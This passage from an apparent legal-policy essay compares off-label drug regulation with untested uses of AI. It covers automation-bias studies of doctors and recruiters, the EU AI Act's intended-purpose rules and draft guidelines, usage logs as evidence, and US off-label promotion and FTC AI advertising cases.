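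Compliance has been uneven. In a survey of 415 hospitals in Guizhou province, 63% required consent for off-label use and 48% had a review procedure. Large hospitals in the same province did better, at 75% and 84%. In one obstetrics department, the share of inpatient off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% in early 2021 to 9% in early 2022, but there was no comparison hospital, so it's hard to know how much of the drop the law caused. Liang and Cai found no sign that either hospitals or courts checked whether a better treatment existed.

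They also examined 46 court judgments and found that hospitals had to pay in 41. Only five of the disputes arose after the law passed, so the judgments are weak evidence of its effect. The reasons courts gave most often were missing evidence (15 cases) and missing consent (11). In one dispute, textbooks supported the treatment, but the hospital was still partly liable because it hadn't told the patient that the use was off-label. Courts relied on experts who accepted Chinese textbooks and official guidelines but not foreign studies. A doctor who follows a good foreign trial could therefore satisfy a hospital committee and still lose in court.

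The American approach is quicker for an unusual patient, but it depends on each doctor knowing the literature. The Chinese approach requires someone to check the evidence, but it needs committees, time and an agreed ranking of evidence, which does not yet exist for most uses of AI.

### The hospital, the recruiter and the patient

The hospital with the triage assistant comes closest to the medical model. Its nurses and doctors can lose their licences, they can examine the patient, and colleagues will see what they decide. But a nurse judging one suggestion at a time cannot know that the assistant misses one heart attack in thirty. That takes hundreds of cases and their outcomes, which the hospital can collect. A catalogue like the Chinese one would suit the hospital well. Summarising records might be on the list, while suggesting who needs care first would have to go to a committee with evidence.

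The recruiter has authority over forty applicants but no licence comparable to a doctor's. Discrimination law binds her employer, but no professional board examined her before she started, and none can bar her from hiring. She also works for the employer, whereas a doctor owes a duty to the person who takes the pill. If she relies on a bad ranking, the applicants bear most of the loss.

American courts often let a drug company warn the doctor instead of the patient, because they assume a doctor stands between the two. No professional stands between the chat assistant and the patient who asks it for a schedule for coming off his sedative. He acts as his own prescriber without a doctor's training or distance, so his freedom to decide is not like a doctor's. He could still ask his doctor or a pharmacist, and a good answer from the assistant would tell him to.

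### How often people catch the errors

When no one is responsible for checking an AI system's output, lawmakers often try to make someone responsible by requiring a "human in the loop". Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

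A reviewer's job differs from that of a doctor prescribing gabapentin because the product can influence the reviewer's judgment. The triage assistant gives the nurse an answer to the question she is supposed to judge, so a mistake by the tool can also weaken her check on it.

Experiments suggest that professionals often fail to catch a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%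 for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The average includes three cases with sound advice, so scores on the faulty ones probably fell further.

Experience helps somewhat. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Although all the radiologists had the image in front of them, inexperienced readers rated about 20% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 80% when it was right. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

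Doctors also miss errors in routine paperwork. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors had called the drafts safe. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

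Reading more carefully would catch more mistakes, but it takes time. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, and concluded that correcting a draft may take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). If an employer buys the tool to save time, proper review can use up the saving.

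The results for hiring are no better. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified men of different races for 16 jobs, with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants had about a minute per CV, roughly what real screeners spend. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the AI favoured one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports.

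In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a 2023 experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some got advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The second group was explicitly warned that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but both groups followed the advice equally often. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

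These experiments are limited because the researchers planted errors far more often than a good product would make them, and several of the experiments used simulated advice or models from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases, which reduces the total harm. But people may not get better at spotting the remaining errors, since a reviewer who has seen two hundred good answers has little reason to keep checking closely.

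AI help can also be worth having even when people follow some of its errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time when an AI assistant listened and made suggestions, compared with 62.3% without it. The researchers also ran the assistant out of sight in the unassisted consultations to see how often doctors made the same mistakes independently. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion matched it 55.8% of the time and those who couldn't matched it 38.8% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The unassisted doctors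 also could not look anything up, which favors the assistant in the comparison.

The most reassuring evidence comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments. Because the trial included no planted errors, it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

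A reviewer can stand in for a prescriber if they have the means and time to form their own view, and some responsibility for the result. The triage nurse largely meets these conditions, especially if the hospital asks her to record her own judgement before showing her the assistant's. The recruiter could meet them by reading all forty CVs first, but she would then have little need for the ranking.

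### The case for letting users decide

There is a serious argument for letting people use AI as they like, without any professional. Most uses are harmless, and users find many good ones that no developer planned. Someone who uses a chat assistant to turn handwritten recipes into a shopping list doesn't need anybody's permission. As Coglianese and Crum argue, no list of uses can be complete, so a rule that allowed only listed uses would ban thousands of useful ones because no one had thought of them. Many people who ask a chat assistant about their health also can't get a doctor's appointment this week, or can't afford one.

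Professionals may not improve the answers either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors, 24 of them still in training, worked through written cases.

Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% for their reasoning, and doctors with only conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. On those cases, requiring a doctor's involvement would have made the result worse.

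But written cases don't include questioning the patient, where much went wrong in the Oxford study. A doctor helps the man with the sedative partly by asking what else he takes and by seeing him again in two weeks.

The freedom to take a risk also covers only risks to oneself. It justifies the recipes and perhaps some of the patient's questions, but not the recruiter's ranking, because the applicants never agreed to it.

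Drug law lets people treat themselves, within limits. Anyone can buy ibuprofen and take it for any ache, because a regulator has decided that people can use it safely with only the packet's instructions. Sedatives like the patient's need a prescription, partly because stopping them the wrong way is dangerous. No one has sorted AI uses this way, and the same chat assistant will answer questions about a headache and about sedative withdrawal.

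Users' discoveries help other people only if someone checks them. Trazodone has been a popular sleeping pill for decades, and experts still disagree about whether it works, even though prescriptions leave records that researchers can study. A patient at home who gets a bad schedule for coming off a drug from a chat assistant may leave no record except the chat.

A sensible dividing line is whether the user bears the risk and can tell when the answer is wrong. The woman with the recipes will notice a missing ingredient. The patient also bears the risk, but can't tell a safe schedule from a dangerous one until the symptoms start.

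## Who decides what a product is for

A doctor who prescribes gabapentin for anxiety doesn't change what the drug is legally for. Its manufacturer's duties still depend on the purposes it sells the drug for, which are treating seizures and the pain that follows shingles. The EU AI Act also ties most duties to a product's purpose, but under the Act, someone who puts a product to a new use may change its legal purpose and take on the maker's duties.

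Lawmakers rely on a product's purpose because the same product can need very different rules depending on how people use it. Honey is a food, but in 1963 a federal court in Michigan held that one seller's honey was a drug because the seller had claimed it cured diseases. The FDA does not regulate industrial silicone until someone offers to inject it into people's bodies. Regulators also need a purpose before they can weigh evidence, since no trial can show that a drug works in general.

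But if a seller could set a product's purpose just by declaring it, the seller could also choose which rules applied. Regulators need some way to check the declaration. With a drug, they can at least look at what it does in the body. A language model has the same parameters whether it is rewriting a recipe or ranking job applicants, so a regulator can learn little about its purpose by examining it.

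### What counts as evidence of a drug's purpose

The US FDA defines a drug's "intended use" in 21 CFR 201.128 and a medical device's in a nearly identical regulation. Intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the company responsible for the label, which in practice means what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence. The FDA can consider labels, advertising, what sales staff tell customers, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company sells it.

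Some companies have argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of a product's intended use. The FDA rejected this when it last amended the rule, explaining in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (Federal Register, 2021) that a seller could then escape regulation by keeping quiet or lying. One man sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, where people knew what they were for without a label. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked "not for human consumption", and a jury convicted the people behind it of selling misbranded drugs. Another seller imported the active ingredient of some cough medicines and supplied it to people who wanted to get high. Five of his customers died within four months, and he went to prison.

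In cases like these, prosecutors used the seller's general knowledge of what customers did with the product as part of their proof. That is reasonable for a man selling balloons at a rock concert. It is much harder to apply to the maker of an ordinary medicine, which also knows that many patients take the drug for uses not on its label.

### The fight over the knowledge clause

For decades, the regulation required manufacturers to provide adequate labelling for any purpose they knew customers would use a product for, even if they sold it for a different one. Every manufacturer of trazodone knows that doctors mostly prescribe it for insomnia, but none can add insomnia to the label without the FDA's approval. On a literal reading, every company selling trazodone was breaking the law because doctors were lawfully prescribing it for insomnia.

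The FDA said it had never applied the clause that way. But selling a drug without adequate labelling can be a crime, and companies did not want to depend on the agency's restraint. In *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, a 2021 post on the FDA Law Blog, the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro describes how long it took to remove the sentence.

| Version | What a company's knowledge of an unapproved use meant |
|---|---|
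| Text in force until 2021 | The company had to provide labelling for that use |
| 2015 proposal | The FDA would delete the clause |
| January 2017 final rule | Knowledge still counted, as part of the "totality of the evidence" |
| August 2021 final rule | Knowledge that healthcare providers use the product this way is not enough by itself |

The 2017 version caused the uproar. Companies had expected the clause to disappear, but Shapiro thinks the FDA arguably made it stronger. Industry petitioned the FDA to reconsider, and the agency postponed the rule, first temporarily and then indefinitely in March 2018, so that version never took effect. The FDA proposed a new text in September 2020, and the final rule has applied since 1 September 2021.

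The last round of debate was over the word "solely" in the FDA's 2021 rule. Under that rule, a company isn't considered to intend an unapproved use "based solely on" its knowledge that healthcare providers prescribe the product for it. Shapiro wanted the FDA to strike "solely", so that knowledge could never count. Another commenter suggested counting it only when the unapproved use was widespread and the company's promotion was a main cause. The FDA refused both changes, so knowledge can still support a case alongside other evidence. Shapiro doubts that the government would bring such a case without significant unlawful promotion. That is probably right, since a jury would want to see something the company did.

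The FDA also explained that a manufacturer doesn't automatically have to provide labelling for an unapproved use when it learns that doctors use its product that way. If the manufacturer sends doctors extra safety warnings about the use, the FDA won't treat the warnings as evidence that the manufacturer intends it. Otherwise, a company that learned of a danger would have a legal reason not to warn doctors.

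The protection applies only when the company can already lawfully sell the product for at least one medical use and the user is a healthcare provider. The man with the balloons couldn't have invoked it. If the rule were copied over to general-purpose AI, a model would fail the first condition because no regulator has approved it for anything, and the recruiter would fail the second because she has no licence comparable to a doctor's.

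Under the regulation, a distributor or seller that intends a product for a different use from its maker's must supply labelling for that use. This requirement does not cover doctors, so an American doctor can routinely prescribe trazodone for sleep without taking on any of the manufacturer's duties.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this in its instructions for use, its promotional or sales materials and statements, and its technical documentation. The definition therefore relies only on what the provider wrote or said, whereas the American rule also covers design and the circumstances of sale.

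Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that doesn't match the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Misuse doesn't imply bad intent. If a provider sells a chat assistant strictly for drafting letters, a recruiter who uses it to rank applicants is misusing it, even if she tries to be fair.

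A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. If it is, the provider's duties include planning for foreseeable misuse. A company that sells software for ranking CVs, for example, has to consider recruiters who reject everyone below tenth place without reading their CVs. The maker of a recipe app has no such duty, even if it could guess that a recruiter might try using the app to rank candidates.

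### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Those definitions work well enough for a product with one purpose, but they are harder to apply to a chat assistant that its maker offers for almost everything. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, addresses this case.

Under paragraph 12, an authority would look at everything the provider has written about the system, including its contracts, terms of service, usage policy and marketing. It would ask whether this material presents the system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses. If so, the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system is high-risk. The Commission means especially high-risk uses that the system is capable of and that a provider could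 reasonably expect.

The Commission considers a bare exclusion in a provider's terms insufficient to avoid this if the provider's examples, presentation or positioning promote the excluded use. If OpenAI's terms ruled out hiring while its sales page showed a manager sorting applications with ChatGPT, the exclusion would count for little. American courts treated the "not for human consumption" label on the incense in much the same way.

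There is a good argument that the Commission has stretched the definition. In the Act, the purpose is what the provider *specifies*, and a company that says its assistant is useful for "work" has not specified hiring. Foreseeability is also supposed to apply to misuse, which the Commission says is outside the intended purpose by definition. But two paragraphs later, in paragraph 12, a foreseeable use can become part of the purpose if the provider has not ruled it out.

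A company that claims its assistant is good for everything is arguably claiming that it is good for hiring. If the company advertises the assistant to every office in Europe and profits when recruiters sign up, it has indicated something about the product's purpose, even if it never used the word "recruitment". Otherwise, the maker of a general assistant would have none of the high-risk duties that apply to the vendor of a dedicated hiring tool, even if both products did the same job. This seems to be the better reading of the Act's purpose, but not obviously of its wording.

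Paragraph 12 may lead to more exclusions than tests. Annex III lists high-risk uses in education, credit, policing, migration and the courts as well as in hiring. To keep all of these uses within a general assistant's purpose, its provider would have to show that it was accurate enough for each. Excluding them would be far cheaper. Developers could go further and train the assistant to refuse these uses, which would be harder to dismiss than a clause in the terms. The FDA already accepts something similar for software in medical devices. It may leave a function out of its review if the manufacturer has locked it, and the manufacturer must then get any required authorisation before unlocking it.

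Classification applies to finished systems, so paragraph 12 covers a product such as ChatGPT and probably not the bare model that a hospital rents through an API. The provider makes the first assessment. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that authorities can penalise a provider that gets that assessment wrong.

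The Commission appears not to have adopted the guidelines by early December 2026. They were due on 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the draft came more than three months late. The consultation ran until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a post by a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission aims to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission has meanwhile finished its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, which appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026).

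Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. However, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use the guidelines as a benchmark. A provider that disagreed with paragraph 12 could go to court, but it would be arguing against the interpretation its supervisor had started from.

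### When the user becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on sale, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties. Under Article 25(1)(c), so does anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system already on sale that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

On one reading, this covers every organisation that starts using a general assistant for a purpose in Annex III. The organisation decides what the tool is for, so it is responsible for that decision. The rule would give employers a strong reason to buy a product built and checked for hiring, which is probably what lawmakers want. It would also put responsibility on the only party that knows about the new use, since OpenAI can't prepare a risk assessment for a ranking it doesn't know about.

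It is unclear what counts as modifying a system's intended purpose. By definition, that purpose is what the provider has specified, and the recruiter does not change the specification, the assistant or its instructions when she pastes in forty CVs. If merely using a system for something else modified its purpose, any organisation that misused one in an Annex III area would become a provider, and few cases in those areas would count as simple misuse. On the narrower reading, a company modifies the purpose only when it does something more lasting, such as writing standing instructions for ranking applicants or telling its whole HR department to use the assistant for this.

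The Commission has promised separate guidelines on Article 25 that explain in more detail when these rules apply. According to a footnote in the May draft, they are in preparation, and they too appear not to have been adopted by early December. Until they are adopted, nobody can say with much confidence whether an employer can become a provider by typing one sentence into a chat window.

### The recruiter under both readings

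Ranking job applicants is almost certainly a high-risk use. Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as treating analysis and filtering as one high-risk continuum whenever they could restrict someone's access to a job, so the recruiter couldn't avoid the classification by saying she only sorted applications. The Act exempts some minor preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

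It is unclear who carries the duties. Paragraph 12 and Article 25(1)(c) can't both apply to the same assistant, because Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that are not already high-risk. So the first step is to establish what OpenAI's material says about hiring.

If the material does not rule out hiring, the assistant is high-risk and OpenAI, as its provider, must meet all the Act's high-risk requirements, including technical documentation, logs and clear instructions for deployers. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that such a company has these duties in addition to those it has as the model's developer. The recruiter's employer is only a deployer, but it must oversee the ranking and tell applicants that it uses the system.

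If OpenAI consistently rules out hiring, and the ranking counts as a change of purpose, nearly all the responsibility moves to the employer, which becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. The employer then needs documentation on a model whose inner workings it has never seen. Article 25(2) normally obliges the original provider to help, but not if that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

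Punzi and colleagues give some idea of how hard this would be. They worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hypothetical recruitment system that used another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. They turned the Act's requirements into questions a provider must answer, and concluded that a company building on someone else's model may lack the technical information to show that it complies. If a bank with its own developers and lawyers has this problem, a small employer with a chat subscription has little chance of showing compliance.

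A third possibility is that OpenAI rules out use in hiring and the ranking counts only as misuse, in which case the assistant never becomes high-risk. OpenAI then has no duty to plan for foreseeable misuse, because that duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the employer isn't the deployer of a high-risk system.

| | OpenAI leaves hiring open | OpenAI rules hiring out, and the employer has changed the purpose | OpenAI rules hiring out, and the ranking is only misuse |
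|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All the duties of a high-risk provider | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| Employer | Duties of a deployer | Duties of both provider and deployer | No high-risk duties |
| Applicants | Must hear that the employer uses AI | Must hear that the employer uses AI | No protection from the high-risk rules |

The third outcome is the worst for the applicants. Discrimination and data protection law would still protect them, but no one would have to test the ranking or even mention it. This outcome follows from a natural reading of both articles, and it will occur more often the more narrowly "modify" is read. A broad reading prevents it, but puts duties on employers who can't perform them. On balance, the broad reading is preferable where an organisation knowingly adopts the practice, since it can always stop, and the narrow reading is preferable where an employer's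 recruiter tried it once without telling anyone. None of this applies to hiring before 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III start.

The purpose is much clearer in the hospital's case, because the hospital set it by building the triage assistant on a rented model and writing the assistant's instructions. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, and the hospital will be a provider whichever reading of paragraph 12 prevails.

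Neither reading helps the patient. Planning a way off a sedative isn't an Annex III use, and a general chat assistant becomes a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. He faces greater danger than any of the recruiter's applicants, but OpenAI would have no high-risk duties towards him unless it presented the assistant as a medical product.

### Whether usage logs should count

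A drug manufacturer knows roughly how much of its drug doctors prescribe, but prescriptions usually don't state the illness, so the manufacturer has to learn about off-label use from surveys and medical journals. An AI developer can often see what users ask for. OpenAI could count how many people ask for a ranking of job applicants, using the kind of software its economists used to sort ChatGPT conversations by subject. For business accounts such as the recruiter's, though, its contracts may limit what it can keep or inspect.

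Under the American approach, such logs would clearly be relevant evidence of intent. The European definition covers only what the provider supplies in writing or in statements, so a developer's private logs don't fit. Paragraph 12 comes closer because it mentions foreseeable uses, but the Commission ties foreseeability to the system's capabilities and doesn't mention observed use. A company could still bring its usage figures within the definition by advertising them, since a claim like "Thousands of recruiters use our assistant" is a sales statement about hiring.

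Usage logs alone could not settle a product's purpose without repeating the trouble over the old knowledge clause. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users will have some who try nearly everything in Annex III, so if logs decided the purpose, every popular assistant would be high-risk for every use. Design evidence has the same flaw. Shapiro objects to the FDA approving a device and then treating its design as proof of an unapproved purpose. A language model can handle almost any text, so its design would be evidence of every purpose.

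Counting usage logs as evidence of a product's purpose would also penalize developers for studying how people use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such studies, though no law requires them to. If each finding could make them the provider of another high-risk system, their lawyers would advise them to stop. Regulators would lose one of their few sources of information about untested uses, while those uses continued.

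Ignoring the logs completely also has a drawback, because a developer could rule out hiring in all its documents while watching recruiters rank applicants every week and collecting their subscriptions. The exclusion would then have no practical effect. A developer can also intervene after release in ways a drug manufacturer can't. Once a pharmacy has the pills, the manufacturer can't stop a doctor from prescribing them for sleep, but OpenAI can make the assistant refuse to rank applicants or add a warning to the ranking.

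The FDA's compromise would work fairly well here. A developer's knowledge of a use wouldn't make it part of the product's purpose, but an authority could use the logs to check whether the developer's exclusion was real. If a forbidden use was common and the developer had done nothing about it, the exclusion would fail, and the assistant would be high-risk under paragraph 12. A developer that warned users or blocked the use should keep its exclusion, just as the FDA doesn't hold safety warnings against a drug company. The AI Office would be the natural body to request the logs, since it supervises assistants built by the company that made the model.

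Someone would still have to decide how common is too common, and logs are an imperfect guide. They record what people asked for but rarely what they did with the answer. For example, a student comparing her CV with invented rivals could send almost the same request as a recruiter about to reject 35 real people.

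## What a maker may say about untested uses

American law gives doctors far more freedom with off-label uses than it gives drug companies. A doctor may prescribe gabapentin for anxiety, but a company that sells gabapentin may not urge doctors to do so.

The ban exists mainly to keep companies testing. A large trial is expensive and may fail. If a company could win approval for a drug for one illness and then promote it for ten others, it would gain most of the extra sales without running another trial. Promotion can also distort the judgement that justifies a doctor's freedom to prescribe for untested uses, because a doctor who has heard only the company's account can't weigh the evidence properly.

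The ban gives a company a reason to test a use only if it expects the added sales from an approved claim to cover the cost of the trial. The makers of generic trazodone can't advertise it for sleep, yet none has added insomnia to the label.

### How a sales pitch becomes a crime

American prosecutors treat off-label promotion as misbranding because it is not a separate offence. The promotion is evidence that the company intends the drug for the new use. A drug is misbranded if its label lacks adequate directions for an intended use, and shipping a misbranded drug to another state is a crime.

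The larger sums often come from the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who causes the government to pay a bill it does not owe. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers off-label prescriptions only if recognised reference works support the use. A company whose promotion leads to unsupported prescriptions may have to pay up to three times what the government lost. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

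Prosecutors used both laws in the case of Neurontin, Warner-Lambert's brand of gabapentin. When the company launched it in 1994, the FDA had approved it only as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the company promoted it for bipolar disorder, migraine, attention deficit disorder, restless legs and various kinds of pain. In one study of bipolar disorder, a placebo had worked as well as the drug or better. The company also promoted Neurontin as the sole treatment for epilepsy, a use the FDA had specifically rejected.

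Warner-Lambert's sales representatives raised these uses with doctors who had not asked about them. The company paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" in Hawaii, in Florida and at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, where they did little or no consulting. When a speaker at one supposedly independent event planned to make unfavourable remarks, it planted people in the audience to ask questions helpful to the company. It also paid doctors to let a sales representative sit in on patient visits and advise on treatment.

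Warner-Lambert had decided to promote Neurontin for the new uses without seeking approval for any of them. Neurontin's patent was about to expire, and the company was developing a successor that it hoped to get approved for both epilepsy and other conditions. If the FDA approved Neurontin for those other conditions, cheap generic copies would compete with the successor.

The promotion increased sales. Sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002, though the Department of Justice attributes only part of the growth in off-label sales to the illegal marketing. The campaign probably also helped put gabapentin at the top of the 2001 survey of off-label use described earlier.

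Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty in 2004 to two counts under the drug law. It paid a criminal fine of $240 million, $152 million to settle federal and state claims over Medicaid, and $38 million to address harm to consumers and fund a programme to correct the effects of the marketing. David Franklin, a former employee who had brought the original lawsuit on the government's behalf, received about $24.6 million.

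Later settlements were larger. Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, paid $2.3 billion in 2009, mostly over Bextra, a painkiller it had promoted for uses and doses that the FDA had refused to approve on safety grounds. That settlement also included allegations about Lyrica, Neurontin's successor, which went on sale after Pfizer had begun the compliance programme it accepted in the Neurontin settlement. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion in 2012, partly for promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children, but the total also covered other conduct, such as withholding safety data on a diabetes drug. Fines of this size evidently did not stop the practice, at least not at first.

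### The free-speech objection

If a doctor may lawfully prescribe a drug for a certain use, it seems odd that the manufacturer commits a crime by truthfully discussing that use. The manufacturer often knows more about the drug than anyone else.

That argument succeeded in *United States v. Caronia* (2012), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug, and the government recorded him telling a doctor about other possible uses. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to introduce a misbranded drug, a misdemeanour. The appeals court threw out the conviction by two votes to one, holding that the First Amendment protects truthful speech that promotes a lawful use of an approved drug. The majority thought the government could discourage bad off-label use in other ways, such as requiring warnings or capping the number of off-label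 prescriptions. Judge Debra Ann Livingston, dissenting, thought the ruling threatened the whole system of approving drugs before sale.

The ruling was narrower than it first looked. Caronia had won his appeal, but no court had ordered the FDA to stop doing anything. Prosecutors had based their case on his speech alone, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Second Circuit invalidates misbranding conspiracy conviction on First Amendment grounds* (2012) notes that the court left open whether such speech could still be evidence of a drug's intended use. Bexis (2012), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, warned readers that off-label promotion had not become legal in New York.

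Amarin, a small drug company, won a broader ruling in 2015. The FDA had approved its fish-oil drug Vascepa for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood. Amarin wanted to tell doctors about a trial in which the drug also lowered triglycerides in people with moderately high levels. The FDA accepted that the trial had met its goal but refused approval, because other research had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevents heart attacks. In *Amarin v. FDA*, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the company could make truthful, non-misleading statements about this use without risking prosecution for misbranding. He reviewed the proposed wording line by line and adjusted the disclosures.

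After the ruling, Amarin completed a large trial of whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks and strokes. It reported a benefit in 2018 and won approval for a wider use in 2019. This is some evidence that companies free to promote untested uses will keep testing them, but Amarin had started the trial four years before the ruling, when it could not advertise the use without approval.

In both cases the protection depends on the speech being truthful and not misleading. This is hard to ensure, because a company can send doctors one accurate report of a good result and leave out two bad ones. Interviews by Chansky and colleagues suggest that doctors act on bad results when they hear about them, so what a company has to disclose along with its good results matters a lot.

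### What the FDA lets companies send

The FDA answered these questions in its January 2025 guidance on "scientific information on unapproved uses". The law firm McCarter & English's *FDA finalizes guidance on communications regarding unapproved uses of medical products* describes the guidance as a balance between stopping companies from avoiding approval by marketing unapproved uses and giving doctors information about those uses that they may need to treat their patients.

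A company may send journal articles, clinical practice guidelines, reference textbooks and material from independent digital reference services, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on communication of scientific information* (2025). It may also send its own presentation of an article if it includes the article. The research should be scientifically sound. The recipients must be healthcare providers who make decisions about individual patients, not patients themselves.

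The FDA wants each communication to state that the agency hasn't approved the use and that its safety and effectiveness are not established. The company should include the current label, describe serious risks relevant to the use, and disclose any author's financial ties to it. It should also describe any studies that contradict the one it is sending. It should keep the material separate from its ordinary advertising and avoid sales techniques such as celebrity endorsements and slogans.

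In return, the FDA does not intend to treat such a communication "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*. This is an enforcement policy and does not change the law. It did not take effect immediately because the White House budget office first had to approve the paperwork the guidance would create, according to Mondaq's *FDA finalizes guidance on communication of unapproved uses*.

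This is a sensible compromise for readers who can evaluate a study, but for most untested uses of AI there is no study to send.

### Specific claims about AI

American law has no equivalent of the off-label promotion ban for AI products. It does ban deceptive advertising in general, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that ban, expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them.

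DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot drafted documents or gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check the chatbot's work. In January 2025, the commissioners approved a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence, but it can still sell the chatbot to customers who use it for legal questions.

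A second case, against Workado, came closer to off-label promotion. Workado sold a tool that guesses whether a text was written by AI, and claimed to have built it from a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model had been tuned to work only on academic writing. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy, but its own tests on non-academic text had found 53.2%, according to *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) by Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau. Like Warner-Lambert with bipolar disorder, Workado had unfavorable evidence about the wider use.

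The FTC's 2026 cases have mostly involved cruder falsehoods. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold advertisers a service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through people's smart devices. The FTC found that they were reselling email lists, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). Final orders in August 2026 require the three firms to pay a total of $930,000 (FTC, 2026). Air AI, which had claimed its "conversational AI" could replace customer service staff, accepted an $18 million judgment over its promises of profits. It will pay only $50,000 because it can't afford the rest, CFO Dive reports.

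These sums are far smaller than the drug settlements. The government paid for many of the Neurontin prescriptions, so it could sue under the False Claims Act for its own losses and reward the insider who exposed them. Few people buy a chat assistant with public money, so the Act will rarely apply.

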